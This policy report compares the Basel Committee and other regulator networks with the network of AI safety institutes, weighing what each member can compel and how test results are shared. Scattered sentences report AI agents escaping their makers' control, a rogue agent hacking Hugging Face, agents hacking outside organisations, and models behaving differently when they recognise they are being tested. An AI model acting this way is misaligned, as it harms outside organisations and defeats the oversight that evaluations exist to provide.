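Jerome Powell, who chaired the meeting, presented the changes as maintenance. In *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026), he said that almost two decades after the crisis, some of the rules it produced might need adjusting. The Basel proposal would preserve the overall level of the core requirements for the largest banks. Economic growth alone would no longer raise the surcharge. To show why size in dollars is a poor guide to danger, Waller noted that the largest bank in the world in 1930 had $6 billion in assets, about as much as a community bank today. Powell also pointed to a stricter rule that would require more large banks to count losses on the securities they hold, addressing a weakness that the bank failures of 2023 had exposed.

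These reasons are serious, but they are stronger for some parts of the package than for others. Double counting could justify lower stress-test losses, and the ban on credit ratings could justify a different test for company loans. Neither justifies letting a bank use its own trading model or the standard method, whichever gives the lower result. The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to about the overall level of capital. Staff said that banks would stay well within the range that researchers consider best, and Barr (2026), in *Deregulating in a Financial Boom*, said that American requirements were already near the bottom of that range.

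The Board approved the stress-test changes in September 2026, again by 6 to 1 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rest was still pending in early December. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that the Board should finalise the Basel rules that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters). She gave no new estimate of their effect on capital, so the final version may differ from the one Barr criticised.

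### How much the network influenced the United States

The Basel standard did not change between 2023 and 2026, and the United States remained a member of the Committee. Yet the American plan went from a 16% increase in capital to an increase of about 1.4%, and the regulators cut other requirements by more than that. The two estimates cover slightly different groups of banks, but that does not explain so wide a gap. The agencies' leaders had changed, and so had the demands from Congress and the banks. Even when American officials wanted strict rules, the network did not enforce its timetable. The 2023 proposal came out six months after the rules should have been in force.

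Membership still made some difference. The Board wanted to reduce capital, yet it proposed new requirements for trading and operational risk, and several governors gave the Basel commitment as a reason. Bowman said the proposals would bring the country closer to fulfilling it. Cook argued that taking part in international bodies helps American banks compete on equal terms. If there had been no 2017 agreement, the Board might have eased the stress tests and the surcharge without adding new requirements. The agreement seems to have influenced the form of the American rules more than the amount of capital they require.

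Barr mentioned another possible source of pressure: foreign regulators need to see American banks as subject to strong enough standards. Since 1992 the Basel Committee has told host regulators that they may restrict banks from countries with inadequate supervision. That threat is credible against a small country but less credible against the United States, because a host that shut out the largest American banks would lose lenders its own companies rely on and could expect retaliation. A host could more realistically demand extra capital from the banks' local subsidiaries.

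A large member can also threaten to leave the network. Bowman said that if the Committee demanded "blind adherence" regardless of national differences, American participation would be questionable. The Committee makes no such demand, so Bowman was not announcing that the country might leave. But a review team grading the American rules will know that the Committee would lose far more if the United States left than if Indonesia did.

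### What the EU and Britain did

The EU has applied nearly all of the 2017 agreement since January 2025, including the output floor that its banks fought. The exception is the new rules on trading. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* describes an act of 4 June 2026 that lets these rules start in January 2027 but largely removes their effect for three years, because banks whose requirements would rise can apply a multiplier that offsets the increase. The European Parliament and the member governments had three months to object and could extend that by three more. If neither objects, the act applies from 1 January 2027.

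Britain plans to apply the agreement from the same day, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025). Britain has delayed the rules on banks' own trading models until January 2028, and the output floor will reach its full level by 2030.

This looks like the race to the bottom that Barr feared. The Commission said that delays in other major jurisdictions could put EU banks at a disadvantage. François-Louis Michaud, the executive director of the European Banking Authority, wrote in *Resilience and reliability guiding Basel III implementation* (2026) that Britain had postponed its rules and the EU had suspended its rules on trading because they were waiting for an American draft.

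When Michaud wrote, the EU had already postponed the trading rules for two years, the longest delay its law allowed, and the Americans had not yet published their new draft. So the original European delay cannot have been a response to the more than 20 departures that Barr counted. Europeans were reacting to the lack of an American rule and to the prospect that it would be late or lenient.

They also had their own reasons. The EU had favoured its banks in 2014, when the American rules were closer to the standard, and a government that wants to help its banks will find it convenient to blame foreigners. The trading rules may also be bad. A manager at the Swiss bank UBS, writing in the same magazine as Michaud, suggested that the Basel Committee should rethink them because they are complex and so many countries have delayed them. The Committee's figures for September 2026 fit that view. The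 output floor was in force in around 85% of member jurisdictions, but the trading rules in only a little over 40%.

Still, the American delay probably did matter, judging by which rules the EU relaxed. The Commission relaxed the rules for trading, the business in which European banks compete most directly with American ones, and only for a limited time. If it had wanted only an excuse to help its banks, the output floor would have been the obvious target, since it costs many of them more. The choice fits regulators who would accept a strict rule if their rivals had it too. This resembles the problem that Dell'Ariccia and Marquez described, except that a common standard already existed and the countries were waiting for one another to apply it.

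The EU's act also does less damage than a race to the bottom would, because it prevents an increase in requirements without lowering them below their previous level. Barr predicted that others would copy the weaker American text, but nobody can test that until there is a final American rule. A decision by the EU or Britain to drop the floor for trading models, or to make the three-year relief permanent, would be better evidence of a race to the bottom. Some banks are already making the case for such changes. Eric Litvack of the French bank Société Générale argued in the magazine that a rigid EU would suffer a lasting disadvantage if others delayed or diluted the standard. But an executive of a Japanese bank warned in the same magazine against concentrating too much on lower capital requirements.

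This kind of competition depends on what a regulator controls. A bank's home-country capital rules apply in every market where it trades, so a strict home regulator puts its own banks at a disadvantage abroad. A medicines regulator decides which products anyone may sell in its territory, so foreign and domestic companies face the same decision. When the EMA's committee rejected aducanumab, for example, European drug makers lost nothing relative to American ones. Regulators should therefore find it easier to keep strict rules when the FDA is lenient than when the Federal Reserve is. Medicines regulators have no more power than bank regulators to change an American decision, but they can keep its effects out of their own market.

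### What the published standard is good for

The Basel text made the argument over the American proposals much more precise. Barr could name a missing floor and count the other departures from the text, Bowman had to explain them, and the staff had to say whether the total was above or below the international level. Without a common standard, critics could have said only that capital was falling, and the Board could have answered that the old level was too high. A common standard helps people who already want strict rules make their case, but it gives them no extra votes, and Barr was outvoted.

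The Committee publishes a regularly updated record of which members have applied which rules, to press the slow ones to catch up. The record can also help governments that want weaker rules, because it shows them how many of their rivals have yet to act. The Commission based its case for relief on that comparison.

The yardstick also does not measure cuts in supervision, because the Committee's peer reviews cover only the written rules. In the March dissent, Barr reported that the Federal Reserve had cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%. In June, he added that the number of formal warnings telling the largest banks to fix problems had fallen by about half between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. The share of large banks rated as well managed had doubled after the Board loosened the rating system. Bowman and her colleagues may have good reasons for this lighter approach.

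The grades now sound slightly gentler. In October 2025 the Basel Committee (2025) renamed the third grade, which the EU received in 2014, from "materially non-compliant" to "partially non-compliant". It said the change would make the order of the grades clearer. It does, but the new name will also make a less damaging headline. The Committee expects to publish its reviews of the new American and European rules on risk-weighted assets in the second quarter of 2029, more than two years after the Federal Reserve plans to finish its rule.

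## What the network of AI safety institutes does and what its members can compel

The Basel Committee can grade a member's rules because it has a detailed standard to compare them with. The network of AI safety institutes has hardly begun to write such a standard. Its closest equivalent is a guidance document from July 2026 on how to run one kind of test, and neither companies nor members have to follow it.

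### How the network began and lost the word "safety"

The American institute founded the network in November 2024. China is the most important country outside its ten members because Chinese companies are the main rivals of American developers. India is not a member either, although the network arranged to meet at an AI summit there in early 2026. No Latin American country is a member.

The ICH, the drug regulators' network, eventually admitted China, but the AI network would find that harder. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists countering "authoritarian influence" among the aims of American participation. For now, to learn what a Chinese model can do, members will mostly have to wait for its release and test it themselves.

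In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and confirmed that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to "long-term priorities" and the pace of AI development. The British institute had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in February 2025, and the American one had dropped "safety" that June.

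### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement and five open questions, set out in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The network agreed that evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, check the results for mistakes and state how uncertain they are. They should also consider different languages and cultures, because a safeguard may not work equally well everywhere.

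No member loses anything by agreeing to this, so it is the kind of coordination Verdier expects networks to manage well. The open questions are harder. Members had not settled how much evaluators should reveal about tests of dangerous abilities, since a full description can help someone reproduce the danger. They also had not decided whether evaluators should use risk models, which describe how the thing a test measures could lead to real harm.

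Suppose an AI model scores 90% on a biology exam. Without a risk model, the score shows only that the AI is good at biology exams. A risk model would require the institute to explain which step in making a weapon stops most novices, and to test whether the AI gets them past it. An institute under pressure to avoid alarming findings could report just the exam score and leave readers to guess what it means.

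According to NIST, the February consensus reflected many of the American institute's efforts, including a draft guide to automated tests. The network's July guidance builds on the same draft and cites it repeatedly. Raustiala found that American securities rules spread in much the same way. Other members now rely partly on the American institute's methods, and the US government has since restricted what that institute publishes.

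Smaller members have taken up the open questions. The Singaporean institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, such as a customer service assistant with its tools and filters, rather than the model inside them. The French institute advised evaluators with little time or money to first identify the decision a test will inform and the result that would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only if these find something. The British and American institutes also wrote a joint paper on analysing test logs.

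### The guidance of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The document advises third-party evaluators, organisations that test models other companies have built, on automated tests. In these tests, a model answers a set of questions and software, often another language model, marks the answers.

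Much of the advice concerns choices that change a score without any change in the model, such as how many attempts to allow. If a model solves a hacking task on 20% of its tries, an evaluator who allows one try will expect a score of 20%. An evaluator who allows ten independent tries, and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds, will expect about 89%. Both figures are correct, so a government that wanted a reassuring number could get one by choosing the settings. Under the guidance, evaluators should record such settings, including how much reasoning effort they allowed and whether the model's safeguards were switched on.

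Evaluators also try different instructions to get the best performance from a model. If they do this with the same questions they use for the final score, the score will probably be too high. The guidance therefore recommends setting aside two to five questions for a first look, using 70–80% to adjust the instructions, and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final score. This makes the final score less precise because it is based on fewer questions. With 200 questions, for example, 50 might be left for the final score. If the model answers 70% of those correctly, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, compared with about 6 if all 200 had been used.

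Test results can also be unreliable if the model finds answers online, or behaves differently because the questions reveal that it is being tested. Evaluators should cut off internet access where the task doesn't need it, read the transcripts and report any sign that the model recognised the test.

Shared methods could make it easier to notice when an institute's testing has weakened. If two institutes test the same model and one reports a much lower score, colleagues can ask which settings it used. But they can only ask if they see the score, so an institute can avoid the question by neither publishing its results nor sharing them privately.

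The guidance leaves out the tests that matter most for severe dangers. It does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents on long tasks, studies of how a model tends to behave, or human uplift studies, which measure whether people can do more with a model than with, say, an internet search. An institute would need an uplift study to find out whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. The guidance points to other publications on some of these subjects, and AISI reports that the network's next work will focus particularly on agents.

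Starting with automated tests is reasonable because new evaluators are likely to run them first. But many of these tests use public benchmarks that anyone can run, so a government gains little by ordering its institute to stop running them.

### Whether anyone checks

The guidance gives members no duties. A member does not have to run any particular test, publish the result or warn the others if it stops testing. The guidance sets no timetable for its adoption and no procedure for reviewing members, and the announcements of the new name and the February consensus mention neither. By contrast, the Basel Committee reviews its members' rules, and IOSCO checks applicants' legal powers.

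American conduct in 2026 put this arrangement under some strain. In February the US institute joined the others in agreeing that evaluations should be transparent. In June it was reportedly ordered to stop publishing on leading models' capabilities. The United States could argue that it broke no commitment, since the February text mainly covers how evaluators should report a test and leaves open how much they should share. But at about the same time, the Canadian institute was arguing for maximum transparency, with only sensitive details withheld, such as test questions about weapons and ways to bypass a model's safeguards.

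The British account of the Seoul meeting does not mention that the American reports had stopped. The visible pressure came from inside the United States. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and by then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support. Foreign colleagues may have complained in private, but the reports had not resumed by November.

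### What the American government can compel

The US institute depends on companies to hand over their models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models, the most advanced ones, before release, Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The order also created classified benchmarks for advanced models, Mullick (2026) reported in *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks*.

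Within two weeks, the government had used another route, export controls, to stop two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited national security, and the company said it would disable both models for all customers (DiMolfetta (2026), *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Later that month Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department also houses the institute, let companies and agencies use Mythos again, saying that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann (2026), *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*).

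In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the pact.

| American measure | What it involves | Must companies comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by the institute | Tests of models that companies provide | No |
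| Executive order of June 2026 | Up to 30 days for the government to assess a model before release | No |
| Export controls | Restrictions on supplying a particular model | Yes |
| Safety pact of September 2026 | Companies police themselves | No |

The United States can therefore block a model, but the institute cannot. The institute's foreign counterparts have little way of knowing what would lead to a block. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August and had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. The administration later declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement it made with a nonprofit after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

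The network's guidance sensibly recommends keeping test questions or answers private, because a model trained on the questions will score higher than it should. This reason does not justify hiding the test procedure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith" and asks for evidence that others can verify.

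### What other members can compel

Britain's access to American models looks fragile. When the White House asked American developers in September to keep new models from the British institute, it assumed the companies were free to withhold them. If British law had entitled the institute to the models, the companies would have faced conflicting demands from two governments, and the White House would have found it much harder to make the request quietly.

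The European Union's AI Office is closer to a regulator than most of the institutes are, because the EU's AI Act provides for enforcement against developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to a footnote in the network's guidance, the EU's code of practice for such models requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. External validity means that test results also hold in real use. A developer that follows the code therefore has to demonstrate qualities that the network can only recommend to evaluators. If the network's members agree on what makes a test sound, their definition could eventually affect what a company has to prove to the EU.

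Other members have influence mainly through the tools and advice they offer. The guidance recommends Inspect, the British institute's testing software, and Singapore's Moonshot, and refers several times to a Singaporean government guide to testing AI applications. Evaluators who adopt these tools will follow many of their designers' choices without being required to. But this influence over testing doesn't help an institute get access to a model that the developer won't share.

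### Two readings of the new names

The new names can be read as a sign that governments have lost interest in safety. The British announcement of December 2025 linked the network's work to public trust, and trust to AI adoption, new jobs and business growth. An institute meant to encourage adoption has some reason to avoid frightening people. In June 2025, according to NIST's summary, Lutnick instructed the American institute to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. The gaps in the July guidance also fit this reading.

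The other reading is that the institutes dropped a contested word and chose a narrower task that can survive a change of government. Judging whether a model is dangerous requires a sound test, and even a government that dislikes regulation may want to know what a model can do. The American institute began under President Biden, and the Trump administration kept it and stayed in the network. The emphasis on measurement probably made that easier.

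Events in the second half of 2026 suggest that having a technical task does not protect an institute's independence. Chris Fall, the US institute's director, resigned in July after three months in the job, without a public explanation (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). In September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). By October the institute had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the head of its parent agency was also its acting director.

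The institute's work has lasted better. It still has a part in the government's framework for testing models before release. According to Reuters, a White House official said the institute's leaders had to be brought closer to the people making decisions about AI because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On that account, the White House wanted more control because the tests had become more useful to it. A narrow technical task may keep an institute open without keeping it independent. The British institute also changed its name, but it still publishes and now coordinates the network, so having "safety" in the name is a poor guide to how an institute will fare.

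### Encryption and a warning outside the network

In December 2026 the American government told Britain about a new threat to encryption without any visible use of the network of AI safety institutes. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the most sensitive US government networks, warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the discovery was new and valid. He said the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

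The NSA and the NCSC already had secure channels for sharing such news, and both wanted time to replace weak encryption before an enemy could exploit it. Holthausen and Rønde's model would predict frank communication in these conditions. Although AI companies had disclosed the discoveries, the network of AI testers would need quite different arrangements to handle secrets of this kind, because it meets alongside academic conferences and publishes advice for outside evaluators.

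The classified channel left the Americans in control of the information. Whitehouse would not name the affected algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. The AI network's guidance and announcements give its other members no right to be told about such a discovery.

The two agencies also responded differently. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The NCSC kept its timetable, which requires the highest-priority British systems to move by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines were not optional. The British prime minister's office agreed with the American assessment that the risk was serious but not imminent, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

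In September, the White House tried to keep new American models from British testers. In December, the US government told Britain about a danger that AI companies had disclosed. Britain depended on an American decision both times. A legal right to test the models would have made it less dependent in September, but would not have entitled it to hear what the NSA knew in December.

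## Which findings from banks, drugs and personal data apply to AI

How much of the evidence from older networks of regulators applies to AI depends on differences such as what a regulator can inspect. A bank supervisor worried about a foreign bank can at least inspect its local branch, but the British AI institute has nothing comparable to inspect when an American developer doesn't share a new model.

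### How AI differs from the older fields

Sharing information helped most where the regulator that received it had strong powers, as the SEC and some bank supervisors did. Most AI institutes cannot fine anyone. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute offers to help developers improve their practices and says it does not seek to mandate requirements. A finding that one institute passes to another will therefore change little unless it also reaches a government that can act on it. But developers are probably franker with a tester that cannot fine them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in its tests of unreleased models.

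A few companies in the United States and China build the strongest models. Members of the Basel Committee often diluted proposals that would have hurt their own large banks, but most members of the AI network have no leading developer to protect, which should make them readier to agree on strict standards. But the United States is home to nearly every model the other members want to test. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the Trump administration was dictating by July 2026 which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. China is not a member, so the network's coverage is incomplete from the start, a problem Beck and colleagues also found in banking.

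Medicines regulators can stay strict when a regulator in another country is lenient, because they control which drugs enter their own country. This kind of control works less well for AI. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a rogue OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A country cannot prevent that kind of attack by keeping the model off its market. The finding from medicines therefore applies to harm done by customers inside the country, and much less to harm that arrives over the internet.

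Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle in AI. Merger authorities dealt with it by asking companies to waive confidentiality, and AI developers could sign similar waivers for their trade secrets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that even competitors benefit from sharing certain safety information, as Boeing and Airbus do, because some of it offers little competitive advantage. But any government could use a finding that a model can break into computer systems, either to repair its own systems or to attack someone else's. If a government makes such a finding a state secret, a company's waiver cannot release it. Institutes will probably share alarming results less freely than their methods and harmless results.

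Models also change faster than standards. Many countries have still not finished applying the 2017 Basel agreement, while Anthropic went from Mythos 5 in June 2026 to Mythos 5.1 by September. At that pace, even a short delay can weaken oversight. Britain regained access to unreleased American models after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The American order of June gives the US government at most 30 days with a model before release, so a tester on a similar schedule would have lost more than half its time. The British institute has also warned that risks now emerge while companies are still developing a model, so a test just before release may come too late. One benefit of faster change is that a bad standard should not last as long. The 1997 compromise over mouse tests influenced drug testing for decades, but a poor AI test will probably fall out of use once models outgrow it.

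Finally, AI has no agreed measure of failure comparable to a bank's distance from insolvency. If AI companies report 10 serious incidents one year and 40 the next, the models may be more dangerous, more people may be using them, or companies may have started reporting incidents they used to keep quiet. The last explanation may soon be common, since President Trump's AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes that countries record the type and severity of harm in the same way and share information about near misses. Until they do, a government that weakens its institute can say that nothing has gone wrong, and its critics abroad will have no figures to dispute the claim.

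### If Washington did not want to act

In a hypothetical case, an American company lets the American and British institutes test an unreleased model. They find that it could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The company still wants to release the model, and the US government would rather not intervene.

| | British institute | EU AI Office | Japanese institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn | Knows already, because it ran the test | Can question the company formally | Only if the company or another member tells it |
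| Publish | Yes, but may lose access to later models | Yes, within limits on trade secrets | Only what it has learned, at the risk of losing its source |
| Demand safeguards | Can only ask | Yes, with fines, for models on the EU market | Can only ask |
| Block the model | No | Yes, in the EU | No |

Britain knows about the danger only because the US government did not object to the test. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute in September 2026, after the White House asked developers to wait for an American review. An administration that expected a test to reveal problems could ask developers to wait again.

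Once British officials have the result, they must decide whom to tell. The network's guidance does not oblige them to tell anyone, and the company may have given them access on condition that they keep the result confidential. The EU AI Office has the most use for the result because it can act on it, but it doesn't need the details. If a British official suggested only that it ask about biology, the Office could put its own questions to the company. The Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

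Publication would put more pressure on the company and on Washington than a private warning would. The British institute could say that the model had failed a test for biological risk without explaining how to repeat the result. But the developer might then withhold its next model from the institute. Similarly, if Japan published something that Britain had told it in confidence, Britain might share less with Japan afterward.

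The British and Japanese institutes could also ask the company to add safeguards, and it might well agree, but neither could require it to. Japan's 2025 AI law set no penalties for developers that ignore the government's advice.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. A Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

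These powers have a gap because the AI Act mainly concerns models that developers put on the EU market. If the company released its model only in the United States, the EU would have nothing to recall. If the model escaped during testing, it is unclear whether the Act would apply. That question has been raised by the Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The unit that would evaluate the model had only 36 staff when the powers took effect.

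So Washington could keep most of the network from learning about the danger, but it couldn't make Europe accept the model. The company might end up selling the model to Americans but not to Europeans, which would protect Europeans only as long as nobody in America used it to make the virus.

### If Brussels did not want to act

Now suppose the developer is French and the Commission is reluctant to act, perhaps because it sees the company as Europe's best chance of catching up with American rivals. Britain and Japan still have no power over the model. But most of the models the British institute needs to test are American, so it could publish a warning about a European one without losing much.

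The AI Office could avoid acting and never announce it. In November 2026 a group of European organisations and researchers wrote to EU leaders to ask for full enforcement of the AI Act, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They complained that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, according to a summary of the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If the Office practised forbearance by accepting a reassuring declaration unchecked, outsiders would see no decision to criticise.

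No other European regulator could overrule the AI Office the way data protection authorities overruled Ireland's, because only the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The network would have lost its best-equipped enforcer. The United States could still put pressure on the developer, since European AI companies depend heavily on chips that American firms design. But the White House or the Commerce Department would decide whether to do so, and the American institute could at most advise them.

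In both cases, another government can check a reluctant one only if it has leverage over the developer. The United States has leverage over nearly all developers outside China, and the EU has leverage over those that want European customers. The network would help by getting the test result to a government with that leverage before the developer releases the model.

### Ways to give the network more force

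*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that AI institutes build systems for exchanging test data more securely and routinely. It argues that developers would benefit because they would not have to supply the same information repeatedly. It compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. But those inspectors work under agreements that bind governments, while most AI institutes depend on a company's permission.

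IOSCO's agreement is a better precedent. To copy it, countries would need laws that let an institute pass confidential findings to a foreign regulator with the power to act. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* adds practical details, such as specialist contacts in each country and deadlines for responding to an incident. The main objection is that an American company may stop lending models to Britain's institute if its findings can lead to an EU fine. A legal duty to provide models would remove that choice, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Britain would need new legislation to impose one.

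Joint test results are easier to publish, and the network has already published some. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three published exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. Larger groups then tested languages and cybersecurity in February 2025 and AI agents in July 2025. Nine members took part in the July exercise, according to the AI Security Institute, and the United States did not. The 2026 study found no later published exercise.

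These exercises were meant to improve testing methods, so they are weak precedents for announcing that a particular model is dangerous. Still, a regular published series would make it obvious when a member dropped out. The usual objection to publishing is that detailed results can help criminals. Members could largely address this by publishing which dangers they tested for and whether the model passed, while keeping the questions and transcripts confidential.

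Countries might also accept one another's test results, so that developers would not have to repeat tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* suggests working towards this gradually, starting with joint evaluations and exchanges of methods. United Nations University's *AI governance arbitrage* recommends that governments recognise common core safety standards through bodies such as the UN and the G20. Either plan would be risky without peer review, because countries could keep accepting results from an institute that had lost its staff or its independence. The FDA assessed every EU inspectorate before relying on its factory inspections.

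Peer reviewers could ask an AI institute how many models it tested, who chose the tests, and whether political officials could delay or change its findings. Those questions would have revealed much of what happened to the American institute in 2026, which a comparison of written methods would have missed. The Basel reviews suggest that members would correct small faults and leave the politically important ones uncorrected. Reviewers would also be in an awkward position, because they would be grading the American institute while hoping for access to American models.

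Canada's proposed global AI safety board may provide a place for such reviews. Prime Minister Mark Carney and AI minister Evan Solomon both want the board, and Solomon called the matter urgent on 3 December 2026 (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). Solomon had already discussed a safety organisation with foreign counterparts (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). The letter to EU leaders also supports the Canadian plan, under the name Technology Stability Board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. Members of that body agree to peer reviews, but its decisions do not bind them.

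A board that could bind its members by majority vote would go much further. The European Data Protection Board can bind its members because they apply the same law and are subject to the same courts. In the AI network, seven of the ten members would make a two-thirds majority, so they could stop an American model over American objections. The United States would almost certainly refuse to join on those terms. A milder version might let the majority order another test or require a finding to be published, but even that would probably need a treaty. The EU renewed its push for a global AI pact in November 2026, hoping that the midterm elections had weakened Trump, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expected the talks to take time.

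### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an arrangement that does not depend on the lenient country's consent. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies, if their oversight met international standards. Other countries could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and stop selling it specialised hardware. Of the proposals, this one deals most directly with governments that weaken their own regulators, because doing so would put their exports at risk.

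The plan borrows its method from international bodies that deal with aviation, shipping and money laundering. In aviation, for example, the United States downgraded its rating of Mexico's regulator in 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add American routes until the rating recovered in 2023. The Basel Committee's 1992 standards gave bank regulators a similar way to respond when a foreign bank was poorly supervised in its home country.

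Mexico had a strong reason to satisfy the Americans because its airlines needed American airports. A group of smaller countries that shut out American AI would have much less leverage and might harm its own companies first. An import ban would also be harder to apply now than in 2023, because so many companies use AI to write software and design products that a full ban could cover a large part of world trade.

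United Nations University's later, more modest proposal would make transparency a requirement for market access. A large market such as the EU could apply that rule to each developer without judging the American government. But an American company could satisfy the EU by disclosing more about its models, even if that government kept weakening its own institute.

### Reasons to keep some distance

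Closer cooperation could lead every institute to miss the same dangers. Several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, the British testing software. Sharing software is fairly harmless, because it can run very different tests, but sharing the same questions and the same idea of what to look for is riskier. If every institute tested for biological risk with a written exam, a model that did badly on exams but was good at coaching people through laboratory work would pass in every country. Romano's objection to the Basel accords, that everyone may follow the same mistaken rule, is probably stronger for AI, since nobody has established which tests best predict harm. Members could agree on how to report results while at least two of them designed separate tests for each serious danger.

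American influence would be harder to reduce, because the US government can offer its partners access to American models. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, it said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. If Washington decides which foreign institutes see a model early, those institutes have a reason not to embarrass it. An institute could therefore become more lenient without any order from its own government. Institutes would want American models even if the network did not exist, so membership is not the underlying cause of the problem. But regular meetings would give American officials more chances to tell institutes what they want.

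Countries may also learn more if they try different rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the governments it studied addressed the same four functions in similar terms, but differed in nearly everything else. Of the seventeen that define which general-purpose models their rules cover, fifteen use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea combine a property of the model itself with a numerical threshold. In time, these differences could show whether a threshold catches dangerous models that a description misses, a comparison that would be impossible if all seventeen had copied the EU.

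Trager, Kreps and Harack argue in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that national approaches are not enough without international coordination. Countries can coordinate and still experiment with their own rules if they agree on how to count incidents, because an experiment teaches little when each country measures the result differently. Experiments are least suitable for dangers that cross borders, such as agents that break into foreign computers. If one country's lenient rules let such an agent loose, people elsewhere would be harmed by an experiment their governments had never agreed to.
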